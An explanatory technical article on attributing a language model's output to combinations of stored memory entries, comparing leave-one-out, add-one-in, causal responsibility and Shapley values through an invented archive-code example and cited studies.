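# When several stored memories together enable what none enables alone: attribution and removal

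## How stored entries reach a model, and how their influence is measured

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces answers using its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its context, which is the text it receives when it answers. Developers often fill part of the context from a store of memory entries, which are notes, records, documents or passages that the system saved earlier or that somebody added. Context attribution means trying to work out which of those entries led to a given output.

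Attributing an output to stored entries is fairly easy when one entry holds the whole answer. It is harder when the output depends on several entries together, each harmless or useless by itself. A person who reviews the store entry by entry can approve every one, and the model can still produce an output that nobody wanted. Most methods for finding such combinations start by showing the model some of the entries, withholding the rest, and observing the output.

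### From the store to the context

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. After a step, the agent may write down a tool's output, a correction from the user or the reason an attempt failed. The system then manages these notes by merging duplicates, resolving contradictions, summarising and sometimes deleting. None of this changes the model's weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formal account in which stored notes affect behaviour only through the text that the system reads back.

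A store can hold millions of entries, far more than fit in a model's context, so a retriever selects which ones to include. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), the dominant design keeps the entries in a vector database. An embedding model turns each entry into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the retriever returns the k entries whose lists are closest to the question's list. In other systems, the model itself calls a search tool when it needs stored entries.

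An entry's closeness to the question is an imperfect stand-in for its usefulness. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

The k entries then go into the context beside the question, and the model writes its answer. The model may still not use an entry that is in its context. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, followed stored entries through 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with three memory systems, using an AI judge to decide what each entry had done. Most entries that reached the context were irrelevant, and the agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, similarly found that open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters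 often ignored the retriever's top-ranked document when answering questions.

Two entries can therefore act together only if the retriever brings both into the same context (co-retrieval) and the model uses both. A high rank in the retriever's list is poor evidence that an entry influenced the output. Measuring that influence requires removing the entry and checking how the output changes.

### An experiment on the context

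Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced context attribution as a problem in *ContextCite*. They distinguish the sources that cause a model to make a statement from the sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, that sentence caused the answer even though nothing in the context supports it. Anyone who wants to stop an output needs to find the sources that cause it.

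The experimenter chooses a subset S of the entries in the context, deletes the others, asks the model the same question, and records a number v(S) for how strongly the output of interest appears. The value function, v, assigns a number to every subset. A model call is one run of the model on one subset.

An experimenter who removes a retrieved entry to measure its influence must not run the retriever again, because it would replace that entry with the next-best one and the experiment would test two changes at once. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) freezes the five entries its retriever returns and tests only subsets of them. The entries stay in the store throughout; deleting them from it is a separate step that affects every later question. The remaining entries should also stay in their original order. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues,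 2025) gave a model two near-duplicate documents and found that whichever came first got the higher score.

An invented case makes the rest concrete. A small town keeps a locked archive box, and someone asks an agent for its code. The context holds four entries:

- Entry A is a note that the code is the founding year of the town hall.
- Entry B is a page of local history that gives the founding year as 1874.
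- Entry C is a visitor's report of a plaque with the same year on it.
- Entry D is the canteen's opening hours.

Let v be 1 when the model can produce the code and 0 when it cannot. To produce the code, the model needs A and at least one of B and C.

| Entries present | v | What the context offers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | nothing |
| A | 0 | the code is a year, but which year is missing |
| B | 0 | a year with no link to the box |
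| C | 0 | a year with no link to the box |
| A and B | 1 | the link and the year |
| A and C | 1 | the link and the year |
| B and C | 0 | the year twice, still no link |
| A, B and C | 1 | the link, and the year twice |

Adding D to any row changes nothing, so these eight rows cover all sixteen subsets of the four entries.

### Three ways to score an output

The zeros and ones in the table are idealised. With a real model, the choice of how to measure v can change which entries appear to matter.

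The cheapest measure needs no new answer. Keep the answer that the model gave with the full context, say "The code is 1874." Put it back below a reduced context one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and read off at each position the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. Nematov and colleagues add up the logarithms:

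v(S) = Σₜ log P(token t of the original answer | its earlier tokens, the question, S)

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) divides the sum by the number of tokens so that a long answer does not score low just because it is long. Randl and colleagues hold the original answer fixed so that the results for different subsets are comparable. The measure is also sensitive enough to register an entry that makes the answer somewhat more likely without being decisive.

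The score does not show whether the model would have produced the answer on its own. Suppose only B is present. If asked for the code, a careful model would reply that it does not know. But if the model is given the words "The code is", 1874 may well be the most likely next token, because it is the only year in the context. B then gets a positive score for an answer the model could not have produced from B alone.

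Something like this probably happened in an experiment by Nematov and colleagues. They built twenty question sets about invented places in which the answer needs two documents. For example, one document names the capital of Suvsambil and the other gives the weather in that city. Each attribution method they tried gave the larger score to the document containing the final answer, even after they swapped the order. They take this as a weakness of the methods, but it may come partly from v itself. If each document had been worthless without the other, removing either one would have lowered v by the same amount, and at least the plain removal scores would have been equal.

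A second leak can occur when the original answer is longer and repeats the key figure. In "The town hall dates from 1874, so the code is 1874", the first figure is already in the model's input when the second is scored, so the second is nearly certain under any context. Scoring only the last few words makes this worse, because it leaves the first figure out of the score but keeps it in the input. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in search agents, whose earlier reasoning can hint at the answer and raise its likelihood even when the search found nothing. The paper's remedy is to score the reference answer given only the question and the documents.

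The log-probability also depends on wording, because it is computed for one particular sentence. A model that would reveal the code in different words can still score low.

An alternative is to let the model write a new answer for each subset and mark it pass or fail. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) notes that a common rule is to check whether the correct string appears in the response. That rule would pass "The town hall dates from 1874, but I have no code for the box," even though this response doesn't answer the question. A second model acting as judge would catch the error, but its judgements would be less stable. *MaxShapley* (2025) cites earlier findings that such judgements shift with wording, the order of sources and the length of the context, and removing an entry always changes the length. A pass or fail mark also doesn't show how close the result was or what happened during the run. In the runs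 that Xu and colleagues examined, 23.2% of those in which memory had helped still failed, while 5 of the 16 in which it had done harm succeeded.

Scores also vary by chance. Models usually draw each token at random from a distribution, so the same subset can pass on one run and fail on the next. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) discusses two ways to handle this: drawing a new output each time a subset comes up, or storing the first score and reusing it. Reusing the score keeps later calculations consistent, but it also preserves the effect of chance on that first score.

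The third measure is a pass rate, averaged over repeated runs. Yang and colleagues define v this way, as the expected correctness of the answer when only S is present. Of the three measures, this is the closest to what matters for someone who wants to prevent an output, but it can miss rare outputs. If a subset yields the code in 2% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power), and the measured v(S) will be zero. Ten runs per subset also require ten times as many model calls as one.

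None of the three measures accounts for what is already in the model's weights. If the town hall were famous, the model might supply 1874 from its weights, and A alone would open the box. B would then score near zero despite being correct and relevant. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four attribution methods on models before and after further training on some of the documents, and found that scores changed with what the weights contained. For the same reason, v(∅), the value with no entries at all, need not be zero. Naudot and colleagues measure it as a baseline, since a model will answer even an empty prompt. Invented facts, like the archive code or those used by Nematov and colleagues, prevent the model from supplying the answer from its weights.

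### One entry at a time

With a value function in hand, the simplest test removes a single entry from the full set N:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Leave-one-out needs one model call with the full context and one with each entry removed. In the archive case, removing A lowers v from 1 to 0, so A scores 1. Removing B leaves A and C, which still give the code, so B scores 0. C and D also score 0.

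The reverse procedure begins with an empty context and adds one entry:

add-one-in score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

*ConMem* (2026) uses this design to test personal memories. The model answers once with no memory and once with a single memory, and all other settings stay the same. A separate auditor then decides whether the memory made a difference, because two answers can differ by chance. In the archive case, every entry, including A, scores 0.

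The two procedures would agree if v were additive, meaning that each entry i makes a fixed contribution wᵢ whatever else is present:

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of wᵢ over the entries in S

Both scores then equal wᵢ, and testing entries one at a time captures all of their influence. Some real contexts come close to this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context. Two of those sentences had nearly all the influence, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

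They measured that effect in log-odds, and the choice of scale can determine whether entries appear to have a joint effect. Suppose a model gives an answer with probability 0.5% on an empty context, 5% with either of two entries and 50% with both. Each entry multiplies the probability by ten, so their contributions add in log-probability and there is no joint effect. Measured by pass rate, the joint effect is large, because each entry alone adds 4.5 percentage points and the pair adds 49.5. Changing the scale would not remove the joint effect in the archive case. Each entry alone leaves v unchanged there, so if their contributions were additive on any scale, all the entries together would leave v unchanged too.

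Checking that the scores add up is not enough either. The leave-one-out scores for the archive box are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which sum to exactly v(N) − v(∅), although v is far from additive. Without C in the context, A and B score 1 each, which adds up to 2 for an output worth 1. Naudot and colleagues use a two-entry case of this kind to show that leave-one-out scores need not sum to v(N) − v(∅). Shapley values, which average each entry's added value over all orders in which the entries could be added, have this sum by construction.

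Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that retrieval logs alone cannot determine each entry's value if the retriever always returns the same number of entries. Suppose there are four entries, retrieved two at a time until every pair has come up once, and v is additive. If every entry's value is raised by s and the baseline is lowered by 2s, every predicted outcome stays the same, because each episode contains exactly two entries. The log therefore fits both sets of values equally well, and at best it shows how much more one entry is worth than another. More episodes of two entries do not help, and the result still holds when v includes joint effects. Determining the values requires experiments that vary how many entries the model sees. In the four-entry example, adding one episode with a single entry and one with three would be enough.

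## What it can mean that no single entry matters alone

Testing the archive entries one at a time gave different results depending on the method. Leave-one-out assigned the whole score to A, while adding each entry by itself to an empty context scored every entry 0. The results differ because "no single entry matters alone" has two readings, and either can be true while the other is false. It can mean that no entry is enough by itself to produce the output, or that the output survives the removal of any one entry.

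### Enough alone, or missed when removed

Suppose the context holds only A, the note about the code, and B, the page with the year, and the model needs both to produce the code. It can't produce the code from either one alone, so each has an add-one-in score of 0. Removing either one stops the model from producing the code, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1.

Now suppose the context holds only B and C, and someone asks when the town hall was founded. Either entry is enough to answer the question (B OR C), so both have an add-one-in score of 1. Removing either leaves the other, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. Relying on add-one-in alone will therefore miss the AND pair, and relying on leave-one-out alone will miss the OR pair.

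Running both tests is still not enough. Suppose somebody saved note A twice, so the context for the code question holds A, its copy A2, B and C. No entry gives the code by itself, and the model can still work it out after any one entry is removed, so all four entries score 0 on both tests even though together they give the code.

*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sufficient from necessary examples when choosing worked examples for a model's context. An example is sufficient if adding it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and necessary if removing it turns a right answer into a wrong one. This definition of sufficiency allows other examples to be in the context already, so B can count as sufficient even if it corrects the model only when A is there. In what follows, "sufficient" means sufficient from an empty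 context.

Redundancy often makes single removals ineffective in real documents, where a report may give a figure in a chart and again in the text. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four models six-page extracts that contained a fact and at least one copy of it, then covered the passage that a benchmark lists as the source. Between 76% and 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When the experimenters covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering the listed passage made no difference but covering all the known copies did. Each of these figures rests on only 25 to 32 answers, from cases selected because they had copies. But copies are common. They existed for 19.5% of the questions in the main sample from one benchmark and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports.

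*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can identify where a model's claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out reached 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, which removes random groups of sources and fits a simple additive model to the results, reached 0.507 on one of those six. The paper's explanation is that when the evidence is redundant, the model can draw on another source or on its own weights, so removing the source it used barely lowers the score.

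A leave-one-out score of 0 is easy to misread. Trinh and colleagues turn these scores into labels by setting negative scores to zero and computing each entry's share of the total. If an entry's share is smaller than an equal split would give it, they label its content as mostly known to the model already. In the archive case, A has the whole total, so the rule would give B and C this label, even though the year is invented and the model could not have learned it in training.

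In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of the context by the information it adds about the output when everything else is already present, so that repeating an instruction cannot inflate its importance. In their example, someone asks the way to a café, one person says to turn left, and another repeats it. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but their formula gives both zero, as they prove for exact duplicates. A reviewer who inspects only high-scoring entries would therefore look at neither copy. They also state that adding a redundant item leaves the scores of existing items unchanged, which cannot be true when the new item copies an old one, because the old one's score then drops to zero.

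Scoring entries one at a time from an empty context leads to the opposite mistake. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues, 2026) compares retrievers on questions that need facts from several passages. Its yardstick scores each passage by the log-probability of the correct answer given that passage alone, partly because removal tests take more computation and depend on the order of the passages. A passage like A, which is useless until another one arrives, will tend to score low. Zheng and colleagues can partly correct for this by scaling up the scores of passages that the dataset labels as supporting the answer, but a memory store has no such labels.

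### Four ways in which entries combine

AND and OR are two of four patterns that matter for removal. The other two involve two more entries, E, which is the canteen's menu, and F, which is a notice against the agent giving out the archive code. In the table, v is the share of the question that the model answers. The last row treats A and B as one item because the notice has something to suppress only when both are present.

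| Pattern | Question and entries | v with neither | v with the first | v with the second | v with both | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | the code: A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Redundancy | the founding year: B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Complementarity | the canteen's hours and menu: D, E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
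| Inhibition | the code: A with B, F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

Entries are jointly necessary when they enable the output together and none does so without the others. They are redundant when each can substitute for the others. They are complementary when each supplies a different part of the answer and each part is useful on its own. Their contributions are then additive, so testing one entry at a time works. An entry is inhibitory when it suppresses an output that the others would enable, so deleting it creates the capability.

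Some attribution methods cannot represent all four. *MaxShapley* divides an answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point by itself, and counts only the best score for each point. Scores add across points, while sources that cover the same point divide the credit for it. This value function cannot represent joint necessity. If the key point is "the code is 1874", neither A nor B supports it alone, so the two together also score zero.

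Whether entries are redundant depends partly on the model. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked models of 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events and gave them up to five documents, each of which was enough by itself for GPT-4o to answer. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, but documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, raised correctness by 17% to 47%. So documents that are interchangeable for a strong model can each add something for a weaker one.

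Inhibition causes the most trouble for someone cleaning up a store. If A, B, C and F are all in the context, the model withholds the code and v is 0. Removing A, B or C changes nothing, so all three score 0 and the context looks safe. The only sign of danger is F's score of −1, and a method that sets negative scores to zero, as the labelling rule of Trinh and colleagues does, discards it. Someone who later deletes F as an old notice will enable the output without touching anything that describes the code.

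An entry can suppress an answer without being an instruction to do so. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama 2 model that was asked to name the latest winner of the US Open women's tennis title from documents of different ages. It correctly named Coco Gauff, the 2023 champion, when the newest document came last, but named Iga Swiatek, the 2022 champion, when that document was moved towards the middle. The older documents had apparently displaced the right answer. If so, deleting them would restore it. This was one example in a demonstration of a tool, with a small model that is now old, so it shows only that this can happen.

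### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

When four or five entries interact, it helps to list sets of entries, because patterns for pairs do not describe such a context. A sufficient set enables the output by itself, and it is minimal if dropping any member makes it insufficient. Removing a breaking set from the full context stops the output, and the set is minimal if putting back any member restores the output.

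In the archive case, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. The set {A, B, D} is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal because D, the canteen's hours, can be dropped. The minimal breaking sets are {A} and {B, C}. Removing the note (A) stops the output, and so does removing both sources of the year (B and C).

Add-one-in finds only sufficient sets with one member, and leave-one-out finds only breaking sets with one member. When somebody has saved note A twice, as A and A2, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A2, B} and {A2, C}, and the minimal breaking sets are {A, A2} and {B, C}. All of these sets have two members, so both tests give zero for every entry.

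The minimal sufficient sets determine the breaking sets, and vice versa, as long as adding an entry never suppresses the output. A breaking set must contain at least one member of every minimal sufficient set, because otherwise a whole sufficient set would remain and the model could still produce the output. This makes it risky to stop at the first explanation. Someone who discovers that A and B together give the code might delete only B, even though A and C together still give it.

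The relation fails when an entry inhibits the output. Suppose {A, B} is sufficient to produce the output, but {A, B, F} is not. While F is in the full context, there is no output to stop, so the definition of a breaking set does not apply. But F may be deleted at any time, which can allow the output. Anyone who deletes entries therefore has to test what remains, even when the deletion was meant to remove something else.

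### How far an entry is from being decisive

Computer scientists faced much the same problem in defining what causes the answer to a database query. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, call a record a counterfactual cause if deleting it alone removes the answer, which is the leave-one-out test. They call it an actual cause if some set of other records can be deleted without removing the answer, and deleting this record as well then removes it. By that definition B is a cause of the code, because once C is deleted, deleting B stops the output. Deleting A first would not count, because that alone would stop the output.

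Meliou and colleagues prove that, for the queries they study, in which extra records never remove an answer, a record is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. In one of their examples, X1 is sufficient with either X3 or X4, which is the same form as the archive case. The idea is similar to the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares that test with the formal definition of cause that Meliou and colleagues adapted.

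A and B are both causes, but deleting A does more. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, express the difference as a degree of responsibility. Applied to entries, it is

responsibility of an entry = 1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other entries that must go before this one becomes decisive. An entry that is not a cause gets 0. Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner takes all eleven votes, five others must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

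In the archive case, A is already decisive and gets 1. B becomes decisive if C is removed, and C if B is removed, so each gets 1/2. D gets 0. With two entries, each gets 1 in a pure AND and 1/2 in a pure OR. Unlike leave-one-out, the measure distinguishes redundant entries from irrelevant ones.

When extra entries never suppress the output, the k other entries and the entry itself form a minimal breaking set, and no smaller one contains that entry. An entry with a responsibility of 1/3 therefore belongs to a minimal breaking set of three. The highest responsibility in the context gives the minimum number of deletions needed to break the output, which is one if the highest responsibility is 1 and two if it is 1/2.

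In an example from Meliou and colleagues, a user asks a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton, thinking of Tim Burton, and is surprised to find "Musical" in the list. Several records are causes of this result. The record of another director, Humphrey Burton, has a responsibility of 1/3, while each of his three musicals has 1/5, because deleting the director's record stops all three films from contributing "Musical" to the list. In the archive case, A has more responsibility than B and C for the same reason.

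An entry with low responsibility can still be unsafe to ignore. If ten pages gave the founding year, each would score 1/10, and removing the year would take ten deletions. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the measure to check fault tolerance, since a system in which no component has a high responsibility will survive the loss of any one of them. The same robustness makes an output harder to prevent by deleting entries.

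The scores also don't show which sets of entries work together, and we need to know that to choose what to delete. With A, A2, B and C in the context, every entry has a responsibility of 1/2. If we change the story so that A2 gives the code as "the year on the plaque" and C reports the year on the plaque without saying what it commemorates, then A works only with B, and A2 only with C. Every entry still has a responsibility of 1/2, but deleting A and C now stops the output, whereas in the original story A2 and B would still have given the code.

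Responsibility also depends on what can be deleted. Meliou and colleagues let the user declare some records fixed. If the operator of the archive agent cannot delete C, perhaps because it belongs to another department, then A is the only cause left. Deleting B can never make a difference, because C always supplies the year. The same is true if the model has the year in its weights.

The measure also doesn't show which of two redundant entries the model used. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. To assign Billy no responsibility, we must also record whose rock hit. A value function records only which entries were present and what came out. Yuan and colleagues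 make the same point about documents. When there are two copies, covering one, the other or both can't show which of them the model read. This matters for explaining a past answer, but not for preventing the next one, which requires dealing with both copies anyway.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition of responsibility, so A's responsibility of 1 does not mean that whoever wrote the note did anything wrong.

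### Whether a joint effect depends on the scale

Real models seldom give values of exactly 0 and 1, and a sceptic could object that a joint effect between intermediate values is only a product of the units. For two entries, the joint surplus is what the pair adds beyond the sum of what each adds alone:

surplus = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(∅)

It is 1 for a pure AND, −1 for a pure OR and 0 for a complementary pair. (Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction between retrievers, in units of information and with the opposite sign, so that a positive number means redundancy.)

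The earlier example, in which two entries each multiply a probability by ten, illustrates the sceptic's point. Suppose an unwanted answer has probability 0.001 with an empty context, 0.01 with either entry and 0.1 with both. The surplus is 0.1 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.081 when measured in probability, which is most of the pair's effect, but 0 when measured in base-ten logarithms.

The objection is sound for cases like this, and the surplus can even change sign when probabilities are converted to logarithms. Suppose the probability is 0.01 with neither entry, 0.1 with either one alone and 0.3 with both. The surplus in probability is 0.11, which looks like joint necessity. In base-10 logarithms it is −0.52, which looks like redundancy, because the first entry multiplies the probability by ten and the second by only three.

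But as the previous section showed, no change of scale can remove the joint effect in the archive case, which is a case of exact joint necessity. Rescaling also can't remove exact redundancy, where an entry works alone but adds nothing once its duplicate is present, or exact inhibition, where a notice has an effect only when there is something to suppress. The choice of scale matters for the many cases in between.

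Probability is usually the right scale for a question about hazard, because the expected number of harmful outputs is the probability times the number of requests. With the first set of figures, 10,000 requests would produce about 10 unwanted answers with neither entry, 100 with one and 1,000 with both. Deleting either entry would therefore prevent 900 of the 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, each entry accounts for half of the rise, which is correct but helps little in deciding whether one deletion is worth making.

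If a single success is enough and the person asking can try again, the relevant probability may be that of at least one success. With ten independent attempts, this probability is about 1% with neither entry, 10% with either one alone and 65% with both, and the surplus rises to 0.47. With a thousand attempts, it is 63% with neither entry and almost 100% with either one or both, and the surplus is −0.37. Either entry alone is then practically as good as both, so deleting one of them achieves almost nothing. The number of attempts therefore has to be settled before asking whether the entries act jointly.

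Log-probability is still useful for finding such pairs. If the pair produces the answer 10% of the time and each entry alone 1% of the time, twenty runs per subset may well show the answer for the pair and never for either entry alone. The measured pass rates then look like a pure AND. The log-probability of the answer can still show the tenfold rise from each entry, though it has the weaknesses described earlier.

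Pass marks can create joint effects too. Yuan and colleagues, for example, count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.8. In the canteen question, the hours and the menu each add exactly 0.5 to the score. With a pass mark of 0.8, an answer needs both entries to pass, which is an AND, while with a pass mark of 0.4 either entry is enough, which is an OR. In a similar case from Rorseth and colleagues, the model must count how many times Novak Djokovic was Player of the Year between 2010 and 2019, and five documents each record one of his wins. The model needs all five documents if the grader accepts only the answer "five", but the documents are complementary if the grader gives credit for each year the model lists.

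The pass mark distorts the result when the outcome itself has no threshold. Someone who learns the canteen's hours but not its menu has learned something useful, and a pass mark hides that. A lock does have a threshold, because it opens only for the whole code. If one entry gave the first two digits and another the last two, grading by the share of correct digits would make their joint effect look like a sum. Even so, part of the code can be useful to someone who has time to guess the rest, since knowing two digits reduces the possible combinations from ten thousand to a hundred. It is much less useful to someone with only one attempt.

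## What the Shapley value says about a joint cause

Leave-one-out measures what an entry adds when it arrives last, and add-one-in measures what it adds when it arrives first. An entry can add nothing in either position and still matter in between, which is why both tests gave zero to every entry when somebody had saved note A twice. The Shapley value accounts for every position. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which groups of players earn something together and must divide it. For attribution, the entries are the players and v is what they earn.

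### An average over orders of arrival

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the value through a random process. The players join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. A player's value is the average amount by which v rises when that player joins. For entry i in a context of n entries, this gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

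where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the entries before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orders in all.

In the archive case, D (the canteen's hours) never adds anything, so we can leave it out. The other three entries have six possible orders.

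| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The note, A, completes the code when a source of the year arrives before it, which happens in four of the six orders. B completes the code only when it arrives after A and before C.

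Shapley's paper contains an economic version of the same case. One trader has a left glove and two traders have a right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. His table gives the owner of the left glove 0.667 and the other two 0.167 each. He contrasts this with a competitive market, in which the price of right gloves, which are in oversupply, would fall to zero. Leave-one-out also gives B and C zero, because removing either one changes nothing as long as the other is there.

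### Four conditions that fix the formula

An average over orders is only one of many ways to divide a total. Shapley's argument for it was that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. *Advances in Value Theory* gives the standard four, which for memory entries come to this:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). In game theory v(∅) is zero by convention, but a language model may need the subtraction.
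- Symmetry: entries that play identical roles get the same score, as B and C do.
- Null player: an entry that never adds anything, such as D, gets zero.
- Additivity: if we score the same entries under two value functions v and w, their scores under v + w are the sums of the two sets of scores.

Sobolev's *Shapley value* lists only three conditions for the 1953 paper because Shapley's efficiency condition also covers null players, the entries with no effect. It requires the members of any group containing every entry with an effect to share the whole value, which leaves nothing for null players.

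The archive case shows how the conditions lead to a single answer. Take a simpler value function, [AB], which is 1 whenever A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. C is a null player here and gets 0, while A and B play identical roles and must share 1, so each gets 1/2. In the same way, [AC] gives A and C 1/2 each, and [ABC] gives each of the three entries 1/3. The archive function is

v = [AB] + [AC] − [ABC]

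where the last term prevents a double count when all three are present. By additivity, A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, recalls Shapley's observation that every value function is a weighted sum of such pieces, so the same steps settle the scores in any other case.

### The same score for "both" and "either"

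With only two entries there are only two orders, and each entry comes first in one and last in the other. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of its add-one-in and leave-one-out scores. For the four patterns described earlier, this gives:

| Pattern | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity (A, B) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Redundancy (B, C) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
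| Complementarity (D, E) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Inhibition (A with B, F) | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 1/2, −1/2 |

The main limit of the Shapley value as a guide to joint causes is that it gives two entries the same scores whether the model needs both, can use either one, or gets half of the answer from each. Only inhibition produces different scores. Larger groups have the same problem. Ten entries get 1/10 each whether all ten are necessary or they are copies and any one would be enough.

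The problem comes from the averaging. We could remove entries from the full context in a random order, instead of adding them to an empty one, and score each by how far v falls when we remove it. The average would be the same, because removing entries in one order reverses the steps of adding them in the opposite order. So if we swap all of a case's sufficient sets with its breaking sets, no entry's score changes.

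The archive case has a counterpart of this kind, in which the context holds A, B and a new entry G that states outright that the code is 1874. The model can now produce the code from G alone or from A and B together. The Shapley values are 2/3 for G and 1/6 each for A and B, the same three values as in the original case. Deleting the entry with value 2/3 stops the output in the original case but not here, because the model can still produce the code from A and B.

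### The case for the value

The Shapley value gives credit to every member of a joint cause, provided that extra entries never suppress the output. If an entry belongs to a minimal sufficient set, then in some order it arrives just after the other members, completes the set and gets credit. An entry that belongs to no such set never changes the output and gets zero. The entries with a positive score are therefore exactly the ones that Meliou and colleagues call actual causes. With A, its copy A2, B and C in the context, each entry gets 1/4 instead of zero.

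Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) chose the Shapley value partly for this reason in *Shapley Context Pruning*. Their system trains a small network to act as v and uses Shapley values to decide which sentences of a long context to keep. They report that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero, and that averaging over all groups avoids this. They also want to keep sentences that are useless alone but critical beside "bridging evidence", as A is beside B.

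The Shapley value can also reveal a combination that currently has no effect. With A, B, C and F in the context, the notice F stops the model from giving out the code, so the leave-one-out scores of A, B and C are zero. Their Shapley values are 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, and F's is −5/12. These sum to zero because the full context produces no code, but the positive values show that A, B and C can help enable it.

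### The case against it

Much of the case against the Shapley value concerns efficiency, the condition that the scores add up to a fixed total. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, explain why a payment rule needs this condition. If a group earns 1 only when every member is present, it loses the whole 1 when any member leaves, but it can't pay every member 1. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, accordingly presents the value as normative, a proposal about what players ought to receive for what they contribute.

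Causal contributions don't have to add up to a fixed total, as Shapley values do. In a pair like A and B, each entry scores 1/2 even though it is fully necessary, so the scores don't mean that either entry produced half of the output or that deleting one would halve it. Responsibility, which has no fixed total, gives each entry 1 when the model needs both and 1/2 when either is enough.

Because the Shapley value shares out a total, the scores of redundant entries also shrink quickly as their number grows. With m sources of the founding year, A gets m/(m + 1), because it completes the code unless it arrives first. If A arrives first, the next source completes the code instead, so each source gets 1/(m(m + 1)). Shapley's glove table shows this for up to eight right gloves, at which point each is worth 0.014. A page that was one of eight sources of the year would have the same score, and a responsibility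 of 1/8. So Chen and colleagues are right that duplicates' scores do not drop to zero, but a reviewer who looks only at high scores could still miss all eight.

Another concern is that the Shapley value averages over contexts that may never occur. An entry is equally likely to arrive in any position, so with ten entries, what it adds to the other nine gets only a tenth of the weight, and the rest goes to what it adds to smaller contexts. If the retriever always delivers ten entries, the system will never answer from only three of them, so leave-one-out is better for finding out what one deletion would do now.

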